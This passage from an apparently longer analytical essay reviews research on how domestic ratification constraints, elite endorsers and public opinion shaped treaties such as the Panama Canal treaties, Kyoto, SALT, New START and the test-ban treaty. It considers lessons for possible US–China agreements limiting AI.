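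König and Slapin placed the governments' positions and the final treaty on a two-dimensional map and compared two kinds of model. In the first, either the Dutch government, which held the presidency, or the European Parliament makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject. In the second, two parties exchange offers, and the one that loses less from delay gets more of what it wants. König and Slapin treated governments with more parliamentary constraints as losing less from delay.

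On questions of substance, the models with constraints predicted the treaty better. They missed the actual outcome by 0.70 to 1.18 units, compared with 1.24 and 1.43 for the models without constraints. König and Slapin conclude that constraints may matter more than the right to make the first proposal. Their figures for institutions and procedures do not support this, since the models without constraints missed by 1.01 and 1.03 units and those with constraints by 1.09 to 4.15.

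Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted on both kinds of question. To ratify, it needed a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and the other governments remembered that Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. König and Slapin also found that a divided country did well if its government was only moderately in favour of integration, as in Austria and Denmark. Where the government was much keener than its parliament, as in France and Italy, the final treaty was further from what the government wanted. These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and the pattern may instead arise because a moderate government is likely to be near the middle of the range, where compromises tend to fall, whether or not its parliament ties its hands.

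In 2002, Simon Hug and Thomas König studied the same negotiations. According to König and Slapin, Hug and König found that governments constrained in more areas gained more from the treaty, and that every member state was better off than before because the negotiators had dropped some of the disputed questions. So the need for ratification affected what the treaty covered as well as which governments gained more from it.

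The evidence for the conjecture is weaker in everyday EU lawmaking. *Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) compared a standard bargaining model with versions that added domestic constraints. The versions with constraints did not predict much better. The best of them combined institutional limits with ideological differences, while those that used ideology alone or counted governments' threats predicted poorly.

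One of Bailer's examples is a law on chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed a plan to let manufacturers use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. Under pressure from their chocolate makers, the Belgians and French delayed the law for years. The final law allowed some of these fats and granted the exemptions that Britain and Ireland wanted for their milk chocolate. Constraints at home had won the opponents a delay and a partial concession, mainly a requirement that the fats come from developing countries.

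*Evidence with insight*, by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, explains why hard bargaining may be uncommon in Brussels. It compares models of how the EU decided on 66 proposals from the European Commission. The most accurate model predicted a compromise, an average of all the governments' positions weighted by each government's power and how much it cared about the matter. Governments usually tried to satisfy everyone, even where the rules let a majority overrule the rest, because each expected to need the others' help later. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, also found that the most accurate model took account of how much each government cared.

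This weakens the case for tied hands. Governments probably care most about the questions that cause trouble at home. If their partners concede more on those questions out of courtesy, or because they expect a favour in return, governments under domestic pressure will do well even though their hands are not tied. The United States and China do not have that habit of mutual accommodation, so threats to walk away may matter more between them than in EU negotiations.

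The European Union's cumbersome procedures may help it in negotiations with outsiders. Meunier and co-authors attribute its frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators.

### Panama and the 67 senators

A 1903 treaty gave the United States control of the Panama Canal Zone without a time limit. By the 1970s Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, wanted the canal back, and President Jimmy Carter was willing to return it, but many Americans were not. Putnam reports that during the talks the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Carter wrote to Torrijos that further American concessions would seriously endanger the treaty's chances.

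The two leaders signed two treaties in September 1977. One would give Panama control of the canal at the end of 1999, and the other would keep the canal permanently neutral and allow the United States to defend its neutrality. Panamanian voters approved the treaties in a referendum that October.

Dennis DeConcini, a first-term senator from Arizona, then asked for a further concession, a condition allowing the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. Carter needed his vote and accepted it. The administration also offered wavering senators favours such as public works projects in their states. The Senate approved the neutrality treaty in March 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than the minimum.

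The condition caused an outcry in Panama, where people read it as a licence to invade. Senate leaders, including Robert Byrd, drafted a statement for the second treaty that the United States claimed no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate approved that treaty in April, again by 68 to 32. Torrijos accepted the result and did not hold another referendum.

The votes showed that Carter's warnings were true. It is harder to say whether they won him better terms, since nobody knows what Torrijos would have settled for if Carter had needed only 51 votes. The clearest American gain came after the signing, when DeConcini could demand a change and Torrijos had to accept it or lose the canal. This is close to what Humphreys' model predicts. Torrijos had negotiated with the Senate in mind and then had to satisfy it again. A foreign government that expects this will hold something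 back during the talks, so the constraint will help the American negotiator less than Schelling's argument suggests.

### Byrd–Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

On 25 July 1997, while governments were still negotiating the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions they hoped to agree on in Kyoto that December, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period.

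The constraint was highly visible, but the demand about developing countries went beyond what the other side could concede, which is the danger Schelling had described. In Berlin in 1995, governments including the American one had agreed that this round of talks would bring no new commitments for developing countries, and China, India and others held them to it.

The American delegation arrived at the 1997 Kyoto climate talks offering to return emissions to their 1990 level, while the European Union wanted industrialised countries to cut theirs to 15 per cent below it. Vice-President Al Gore flew in and told the delegation to be more flexible. The two sides agreed on targets of 7 per cent below 1990 for the United States and 8 per cent for the European Union. The Americans also obtained a system for trading emission rights between countries, which they had wanted badly, but developing countries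 accepted no limits.

The United States signed the protocol in November 1998. President Bill Clinton's administration said it would not submit the text to the Senate until important developing countries participated meaningfully, and never submitted it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol.

The Senate's resolution may have helped the Americans get emissions trading and a smaller cut than the Europeans had proposed, but Washington had its own economic reasons for wanting both. The Americans got nothing on the resolution's central demand. The resolution limited what the Senate would approve but not what the president could sign, and other governments could see that. Those governments may have hoped the senators would soften once a treaty existed, or they may have believed the senators and gone ahead because they valued an agreement even without the United States. The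 protocol took effect in 2005 among the countries that had ratified it.

Kyoto is an odd case of involuntary defection, since Clinton knew when he signed that he did not have the votes in the Senate. His signature pleased governments and voters who wanted climate action, and he avoided a defeat by not submitting the treaty to the Senate.

### When foreign governments believe the claim

Negotiators can easily claim to face trouble at home. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." Foreign governments therefore look for evidence they can check, such as a voting rule, a count of likely votes or an earlier defeat. Denmark had all of these in 1997. Negotiators can even create such evidence by submitting a trial agreement and letting the legislature reject it.

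They also ask whether the leader could remove the obstacle if he wished. Carter needed the Senate's consent to hand over the Panama Canal, but Clinton could sign the Kyoto Protocol despite the Senate's opposition. A dictatorship can't use public opinion as a convincing excuse. A Yugoslav diplomat more or less admitted this after his country settled its dispute with Italy over Trieste in 1954, when he said that the government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to.

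The negotiator must also convince the other side that the deal on the table will pass. If he complains too much about his legislature, they will doubt that he can deliver anything. Putnam says the negotiator should try to show that the proposed terms are certain to win approval and that slightly worse ones are likely to fail. Such a narrow claim is hard to prove to foreigners, who often misread politics in other countries. Putnam found that even the negotiators at the Bonn summit, who were allies and knew each other well, were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics.

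If an American negotiator in talks on compute said that a deeper cut would never get the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty, his Chinese counterpart could ask why the president did not submit the agreement to both houses as a law instead, as Nixon did with strategic missiles in 1972. The American's claim would be much stronger if the president could show that he lacked a simple majority too.

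## Whose approval decides: voters, legislators or specialists?

Carter won some of the Senate votes for the Panama Canal treaties by bargaining with individual senators, and he did not need most voters to support the treaties. Some political scientists think most foreign policy works this way. In their view, legislators, senior officials and generals decide what a president can agree to with another country, and most voters pay too little attention to affect it. If they are right, the views of a few well-placed senators are a much better guide to what a negotiator can sign than opinion polls about AI.

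Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turned this view into a mathematical model of arms control. They started from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a president with a long anti-communist record could make peace with a communist country without looking weak. They argue that a more dovish president could have gone too, but would have had to concede more at home. They call the difference the ratification premium, the extra side payments that a leader thought soft on the adversary must make to get an arms agreement ratified.

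### Why senators believe a hawk

The model has three domestic actors. The president negotiates the treaty and knows whether the adversary will keep its side. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides the outcome, does not know this. In the US Senate, she is the senator whose vote brings the total to 67. The endorser is a legislator with expert knowledge, such as a senior member of the armed services committee, who knows as much about the adversary as the president does. The other legislators take his approval as a sign that a deal is safe.

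Each country devotes a share of its resources, m, to military effort. A person in the home country, D, facing a foreign country, F, values the result at

(1 − m_D) + g·m_D/(m_D + m_F)

The first part is what the country has left to consume. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing over, which grows with its share of their combined military effort. The number g measures hawkishness, or how much the person cares about that share compared with consumption.

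Suppose both countries start with a military effort of 0.2 and sign a treaty to cut it to 0.1. The pivotal legislator has g = 1, and a dovish president has g = 0.3.

| Outcome | Value to the legislator (g = 1) | Value to the dove (g = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Both countries cut | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Only the home country cuts | 1.23 | 1.00 |

Both gain if the adversary complies. If it cheats, the legislator is worse off than with no treaty, but the dove is still better off because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. With these numbers, anyone whose g is below 0.6 would prefer a treaty that the adversary breaks to no treaty.

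If a president as hawkish as the legislator signs a treaty, she can infer that the adversary is trustworthy, since such a president would not have signed otherwise. She can infer nothing from a dovish president's signature, because he would sign either way. If she approved every treaty he brought her, he would bring her bad ones too, so she has to reject some of them, including some good ones. But a president who is hawkish enough will refuse even the smallest cut the foreign government would accept, so there will be no treaty to ratify.

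An endorser can save the dove's treaty from rejection. He knows whether the adversary will comply and does not want cuts if it won't, so his approval is good evidence that it will. But legislators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so the endorser may object to cuts that the pivotal legislator would accept. The dove can then propose smaller cuts, risk defeat, or offer the endorser something in return for his support.

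Suppose the endorser has g = 2, and the dove has negotiated a treaty in which the adversary cuts to 0.1 and the home country to 0.07. Even if the adversary complies, the endorser's value falls from 1.80 to 1.75, so he will not support the treaty. It would raise the pivotal legislator's value from 1.30 to 1.34, but she cannot tell that it is safe. The president then promises to spend an extra 0.01 on forces that the treaty does not cover. This raises the endorser's value to 1.81, so he endorses the treaty.

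If the adversary were going to cheat, the endorser would demand an extra 0.13, which would cancel the whole cut and leave the president with nothing to gain. The legislator can therefore judge from the size of the payment whether the treaty is safe, and can believe the endorser even though she knows the president paid for his support. This works only if she can see the payment, and it works better when the payment is for defence. Kreps and colleagues point out that an endorser who accepted an unrelated favour would look bad and find it harder to argue that the treaty was safe.

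Party rivalry makes it harder to get a treaty through the Senate. In the model, a senator who gains from denying the president a success behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such motive, so nobody can tell from their votes which of them opposes the treaty on principle. As the parties move apart, a Democratic president has to offer more in return for a treaty, settle for smaller cuts, or use an executive agreement to avoid the Senate.

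Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model because, they say, voters know few details of arms control and give it little weight. The model therefore shows how ratification would work if voters were unimportant, but it cannot test that assumption.

### SALT I and SALT II

Kreps and colleagues applied the model to two pairs of nuclear treaties with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democratic president signed the other. The treaties included agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) and a Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

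| Agreement | President | Senate vote | Main side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 on each of two agreements | Weapons programmes that Nixon already wanted |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | None | Faster growth in the defence budget |
| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 | Almost none |
| New START (2010) | Barack Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons |

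SALT I consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting the construction of new missile launchers for five years. The Democrats controlled Congress and were fighting Nixon over money for the Vietnam War, but by January 1972 his officials were hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, asked for new weapons in return for their support, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Nixon gave up little by agreeing. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who had negotiated part of SALT I through a secret channel, later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs had asked for.

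Nixon still courted the hawks. Before the Moscow summit, he told an aide to assure conservative senators and opinion makers that he was not being taken in. The most important hawk, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, complained that the agreement left the Soviet Union with more missiles. The White House backed his amendment demanding equal numbers in the next treaty, and Jackson in effect accepted a promise that Nixon would fix the problem later. Kissinger's deputy observed that the Republican right had "nowhere else to go."

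Carter could not rely on that kind of trust. In his inaugural address, he had said his ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and he then cancelled the B-1 bomber. In November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that he had to keep all his votes and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

Carter's officials looked for a senator to endorse the SALT II treaty. They first tried Senator Henry Jackson, letting one of his protégés join the negotiating team, but the protégé resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. They then tried Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who wanted to run for president and came out against the treaty in June 1979. Their third choice was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia and an expert on the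 armed forces. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT was so complicated "it hurts your head," and that most senators looked for somebody they could trust.

Nunn publicly made his support for the treaty conditional on higher defence spending. Carter had asked for spending to grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and in August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted. The Pentagon had not asked for that much, and senators on the left had already warned him not to offset the treaty with weapons it did not cover. On 12 December, Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent.

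By then the treaty had other problems. In August, officials had been arguing over whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba, left over from the 1962 missile crisis, had a combat role, and the argument became public. According to the political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose history of the debate Kreps and colleagues rely on, the dispute delayed the Senate hearings, reduced confidence in Carter, and made senators worry more about whether American intelligence could detect cheating. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November, by 9 votes to 6. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, the administration gave up on ratification.

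Caldwell believes that the Senate would have ratified SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter had nearly secured ratification through concessions before events led senators to demand more than he could give. This is plausible but hard to confirm. On 17 December, five days after Carter announced his increase in defense spending, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain that the country was still slipping behind militarily, and only 34 senators could defeat the treaty.

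The dispute over the brigade is also hard to explain by the views of elites alone. The troops were not new, so they did not change the military balance. The treaty lost momentum because a private disagreement among officials had become public. Senators made the decision, but news coverage affected how much they thought the treaty would hurt them politically.

### SORT and New START

Bush's officials negotiated SORT in about five months in 2002. The treaty required the United States and Russia each to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it flimsy, mainly because it had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in START I, an earlier treaty. The Senate rejected his attempt to strengthen it and approved SORT unanimously in March 2003. The Democrats who wanted deeper cuts voted for it because they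 preferred a modest treaty to none.

New START limited deployed warheads to 1,550. By some measures it required smaller cuts than SORT, because it counted each bomber as one warhead. Obama's officials expected an easy vote, but they needed at least nine Republican votes. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who believed in a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who then worked on the National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have got the best deal.

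Republican senators left the bargaining largely to Jon Kyl of Arizona, an expert and a long-standing opponent of arms control treaties. The administration contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. In May 2010, it promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, which Obama said was more than he would have chosen to spend, and in November it added about $4 billion. Kyl still refused to support the treaty. Obama kept the funding offer in place and won the endorsement of a different Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee. He also had the support of five former Republican secretaries of state and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

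Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the intelligence committee, also vouched for the treaty. She told the Senate that it had been carefully vetted, according to the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). In the model, her word would carry less weight than Corker's with a doubtful Republican, because a dovish senator might have supported the treaty even if it were unsafe.

These comparisons support the model but do not isolate the effect of the president's reputation. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, Democrats and Republicans were further apart, and the START I inspection system had expired, so senators had a new one to examine. The Soviet Union also looked more threatening in 1979 than in 1972. A Republican president might have had trouble in 1979 and 2010 too, though probably less. Some of the endorsers do not fit the model neatly. A standard measure based on voting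 records places Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, while the model's interesting cases involve an endorser to the right of that senator. Kyl accepted a large concession, or at least did not turn it down, and still voted no. Party rivalry could explain his vote, but it could also explain almost any other refusal.

The claim that voters were paying little attention in 2010 has better support. Pew Research Center's *Public's Views on Lame-Duck Issues* (2010), a survey from early December, found that 52 per cent of Americans had heard a little about New START and 31 per cent had heard nothing, shortly before the Senate voted on the treaty. Among those who had heard at least a little, 54 per cent wanted the Senate to ratify it and 24 per cent did not. Republicans in this group were almost evenly split, with 38 per cent for the treaty and 37 per cent against. About a third of the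 Republican senators who voted supported it.

Other polls also found majorities for the treaty, though their sizes varied. In April 2010, CNN told people that Obama and the Russian president had signed a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons and asked whether the Senate should approve it. Seventy per cent said yes, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Polling shows New START widely supported* (2010). In December, 51 per cent told Gallup that they would vote for it and 30 per cent that they would vote against it (Gallup, 2013). But when Gallup (2010) asked which issues Congress should deal with before the end of the year, 40 per cent called the treaty very important, well below the figures for taxes and unemployment benefits. A senator who voted against New START was probably going against what most people wanted, but few of them were likely to remember the issue at the next election.

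### The test-ban treaty of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 51 voted against, and one voted "present". Only four Republicans supported it, according to USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

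Most Americans with an opinion disagreed with the Senate's defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* (Moore, 1999) reports a Gallup survey taken the week after the vote, in which 59 per cent said the Senate should have ratified the treaty and 29 per cent said the Senate should have defeated it. Even Republicans favoured ratification, by 50 per cent to 39. Yet only 26 per cent knew that the Senate had defeated the treaty, and only 8 per cent had followed the arguments very closely. When Gallup added the option of withdrawing the treaty and considering it later, support for ratification fell to 44 per cent.

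Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) instead measured opinion of the Senate's rejection of the treaty. Forty-seven per cent of Americans thought the rejection was a bad thing and 26 per cent a good thing, while Republicans were evenly split at 37 per cent each. Half the public had not heard about the vote. Most people nevertheless said it was very important to hear the presidential candidates' views on the treaty. This is weak evidence that the treaty would have affected their votes, because people often tell interviewers that a serious subject matters to them.

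The way the treaty failed is better evidence for the power of insiders than the polls are. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings unless Clinton first submitted other agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol. Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, written by a campaigner for the treaty, describes what happened next. In July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings. Meanwhile, Kyl and a former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, were quietly lobbying uncommitted Republicans. Kyl said that by 14 September he had the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty. Two weeks later, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote at short notice, and the Democrats accepted because they feared that refusing would mean years of further delay.

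This left less than two weeks. Richard Lugar, a Republican expert on arms control, complained that many senators knew little about the treaty and said he would vote against it. John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, also announced his opposition, as did Chuck Hagel and Pete Domenici, two other Republicans whose support the treaty's advocates had hoped for. The treaty then had no Republican endorser who could reassure the rest of the party.

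Endorsements from outside the Senate did not make up for this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Hugh Shelton, told senators that the treaty would make the world safer, and the White House published a long list of generals and scientists who agreed, which International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reproduces. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories were more cautious in their support. They were confident they could maintain the weapons without testing but could not guarantee it indefinitely, and opponents used the lack of a guarantee to argue against the treaty.

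On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. The agreement that had scheduled the vote required unanimous consent for a postponement, and five conservative Republicans told Lott they would block it. Their objection was enough to prevent a postponement, and the public majority for the treaty had no effect on the result.

Clinton was the kind of president the model predicts will have trouble, and he made no serious attempt to bargain for an endorsement. In 1997 he had won Senate approval for a treaty banning chemical weapons after accepting a long list of conditions that sceptics wanted. In 1999 the administration offered six safeguards, including a right to withdraw and resume testing, but senators had no time to bargain over them. The Arms Control Association also blames Clinton for starting his campaign only in the last days before the vote, when most of the senators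 he needed had already committed. The treaty's defenders have an interest in blaming tactics, since the alternative is that senators understood the treaty and disliked it. Opponents said afterwards that they shared its aims but thought it was flawed, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). But the vote split so closely along party lines that it is hard to explain by the treaty's merits alone.

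### Insiders and elite cues

Elizabeth Saunders, who helped develop the ratification model, extends the argument to war in *The Insiders’ Game* (2024). She argues that when democratic leaders consider using force, their main audience is other members of the elite, whom they can often win over with concessions. This challenges the common view that these leaders are cautious about using force because they fear that voters will punish them. She studies three groups in the United States: legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials. They can make a policy harder for a president to pursue by withholding resources, or embarrass him by revealing that it is going badly.

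*Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin, 2026), a review by a former Pentagon official, finds the argument convincing and singles out two of its cases. In Lebanon in 1982–84, President Ronald Reagan, the State Department and the White House staff wanted American troops to do more for the Lebanese government, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the Joint Chiefs did not. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, Weinberger apparently did not carry out Reagan's orders to widen the rules for using force. Their disagreement eventually forced Reagan to choose, and he withdrew the marines early in 1984.

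In 2009, Obama faced a similar split over Afghanistan. The military wanted a large campaign against the Taliban, and Vice-President Joe Biden wanted a smaller one aimed at terrorists. Obama sent more troops but announced when they would start to leave, a compromise that was not his first choice. He then required every senior adviser to object at once or support the decision wholeheartedly. He made a similar compromise the next year on New START, when he agreed to spend more than he wanted on nuclear weapons to get the votes.

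The cases are about wars, which a president can often start without a vote. A treaty needs a vote, so elites should have even more control over arms agreements than over the use of force. Karlin asks where these elites get their information and how they judge whether a president will listen to them. If senators and officials form their opinions from newspapers and constituents' letters, the public could be influencing the decision through them.

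Research on elite cues examines how politicians influence public opinion. Most people know little about foreign policy, so they take their opinions from politicians they trust. As Saunders summarises the work of John Zaller and Adam Berinsky, the public generally supports a policy when political leaders agree on it and divides, usually by party, when they disagree. People who know a lot about politics are especially likely to divide this way. On this view, polls mostly reflect what party leaders have already said, and a negotiator who wins over the other party's leaders should gain the support of its voters too.

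The arms control polls fit this theory only partly. In 1999, nearly all Republican senators voted against the test ban, but more Republican voters supported it than opposed it, probably because most of them had not heard what their senators thought. Pew found that 35 per cent of people who knew something of the senators' reasons approved of the rejection, compared with 21 per cent of those who did not, as the theory would predict if the opponents' arguments persuaded some listeners. But men had heard more about the vote than women and were also more favourable to the rejection, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between men and women. Gallup, however, found that 68 per cent of people who followed the issue closely favoured ratification, a higher share than among the inattentive.

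These results suggest that politicians did not need to change the public's mind to defeat the treaty, because so few people were watching that public opinion could be ignored. This is a less durable reason to discount public opinion than the claim that voters follow their leaders. If voters do follow their leaders, publicity is harmless to an agreement that the leaders of both parties support, but it could change the outcome if leaders can ignore voters only because few are paying attention.

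Saunders also describes a critique of the elite-cue theory from research on the psychology of opinion, which has found that the public has some views of its own about the use of force and that leaders cannot manipulate those views at will. The same may be true of AI, which, unlike nuclear warheads, people encounter at work and at home.

### Do elites act on what they expect voters to do?

Voters might matter even if they never hear about a treaty. A senator who expects an opponent to attack her for being soft on Russia will vote against the treaty to avoid the attack, without voters visibly doing anything. Saunders herself notes the puzzle that democratic leaders behave as if a poorly informed public will hold them accountable.

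Public opinion seems to matter even in the elite theory's own cases. Baker's rejection of SALT II is hard to separate from his plan to run for president. Carter's staff worried about how it would look to buy votes with defence money at a time of high inflation. During the Lebanon crisis, Reagan wrote in his diary that "the people just don't know why we're there," and surveys at the time showed he was right. The theory's model also depends on Democrats having a reputation as doves, including among voters. Kreps and colleagues suggest that this reputation survives because voters notice the treaty but not the extra weapons offered to win support for it.

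Fear of public opinion also helps to explain the timing of the test-ban vote. Republicans later said that they had expected the White House to begin a publicity campaign, knew that most Americans favoured the treaty, and doubted that they could keep delaying once the public was paying attention. So they held the vote before the campaign could start. If this account is true, public opinion led the senators to vote sooner.

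Their confidence was justified. Some Democrats vowed to make the rejection an issue in the 2000 election. Moore doubted this would work, because so few people knew about the vote a week after it happened and even fewer would remember it a year later.

Elections also affect treaties by changing who sits in the Senate. Republicans made large gains in the November 2010 elections, and Kreps and colleagues report that the ratification premium for New START then rose. Few people had heard much about the treaty even a month later, so it is unlikely that many voted with it in mind or meant to raise the premium.

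Case histories cannot settle how much of a senator's behaviour comes from her own convictions and how much from her guesses about voters, because both usually lead to the same vote. Experiments in which researchers show politicians poll results and observe their reactions can separate the two more clearly. The arms control cases do support the narrower conclusion that when few people are paying attention, a majority in the polls is not enough to get an agreement ratified, and a handful of specialists can decide the outcome.

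This conclusion applies more easily to some AI agreements than to others. Kreps and colleagues expect their model to work best where the subject is technical and few interest groups take part. A limit on AI in nuclear command would fit that description better than a cap on compute. Companies affected by a cap would give legislators information, as they do in trade policy, and so reduce the president's advantage in knowledge. The side payments could also undermine the purpose of the cap. A president who won senators' votes for it by spending more on military AI outside the agreement would restrain AI less than the text suggested.

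The need for ratification constrains a president who wants a new agreement but does little to stop one who is content to let an old one expire. New START was due to expire in February 2026, and Russia had offered to keep to its limits for longer. Trump told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires." As the date approached, 72 per cent of registered voters believed that removing all limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons would make the United States less secure, according to *Vast Majority of Americans Want Trump To Accept Putin’s Offer*, a report by the anti-war website Antiwar.com.

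## Do leaders give way to public opinion, and can it push them towards a deal?

The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 while few voters were paying attention. Leaders may behave differently when many are, and political scientists have studied the effect of public attention mainly in crises that could lead to war. A president who publicly threatens force must then either use it or be seen to back down.

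### The price of backing down

James Fearon set out the standard theory of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. In Fearon's model, each of two governments in a dispute can attack, give way or hold out a little longer. The longer a government holds out in public, the greater its audience cost if it gives way.

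Suppose a government would lose 10 points by fighting and 6 by giving up the territory in dispute. It would rather give way, and its opponent knows this. If it makes a public threat and would lose another 5 points for backing down (an audience cost), giving way would lose it 11 in total, so its opponent has reason to believe the threat. An audience cost of 3 would not be enough, because giving way would lose it only 9. Fearon expected elected leaders to lose more by backing down than dictators do, which would make their threats easier to believe.

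By the same reasoning, voters can help a government make a believable promise. If it would gain 4 points by breaking a limit on compute but lose 5 when voters punished it, it will keep to the limit. Voters can punish a broken promise only if they hear about it, so the theory depends on a free press, as Potter and Baum (2010) argued in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*.

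In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) looked for these costs in a survey of more than 1,000 American adults. They all read about a country that invaded and conquered its neighbour. In one version, the US president said he would stay out, and he did. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with a third of the other group, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was wider when the president had gone further before backing down, and politically active people reacted especially strongly.

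Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that this experiment did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval he would lose by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down may lose more by sending troops. Some of the disapproval may also be a response to the threat itself rather than to the leader's inconsistency. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that part of the public punishes a leader for threatening force at all.

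Historical research has supported the theory of audience costs less than surveys have. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that would commit them. The public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Dictators who were threatened also did not seem to reason as the theory predicts. A year later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

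Kenneth Schultz, who later helped to develop the ratification model, had already pointed out a problem with this kind of evidence. Leaders who fear audience costs will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the historical record will contain few leaders who were punished for backing down. His point is sound, but it makes the theory hard to disprove.

In a trade experiment, *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tested whether people care more about consistency or about the policy itself. Learning that a new trade barrier broke an agreement mattered mainly to people with no opinion on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed trade barriers reacted little. If AI is similar, voters who strongly want to race China would forgive a president who breaks an agreed limit on compute, and those who fear AI would have been angry even without an agreement, so the breach would mainly affect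 the views of undecided voters.

### Experiments on politicians

These surveys measured what voters say they would do. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) tested whether politicians react to voters. They presented current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with a hypothetical crisis in which armed men had crossed from Lebanon through a tunnel, some had escaped back, and the government was considering an attack on their bases. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the public strongly supported an attack, and the other half read that the public strongly opposed it.

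The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they believed that a government that defied the public would suffer heavily for it. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and 76 per cent of the participants were former members. Former members do not have to face voters again, so they may have answered more freely than sitting politicians would act. With about 43 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 percentage points, so the study could detect only a large effect and could not measure its size precisely.

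Tomz and colleagues also asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between imaginary parties or candidates. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and much more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Voters might therefore influence foreign policy through the leaders they elect, even if those leaders later ignore the polls. But the Israeli participants first had to study a table comparing each pair of parties' policies and confirm where they differed. Few people prepare this carefully for a real election, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much foreign policy affects real votes.

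Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia published a similar experiment on members of the British Parliament in 2022. They told some members what the public thought about a military deployment abroad, and those members' own views moved towards the public's. Their work challenges the older view, described in SMU's *Colin Powell Fellowship*, that politicians can ignore a poorly informed public. *Atomic Responsiveness* surveyed British parliamentarians and American and British officials, and found that strong public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them. Public opinion had less effect on their willingness to endorse retaliation after a nuclear attack.

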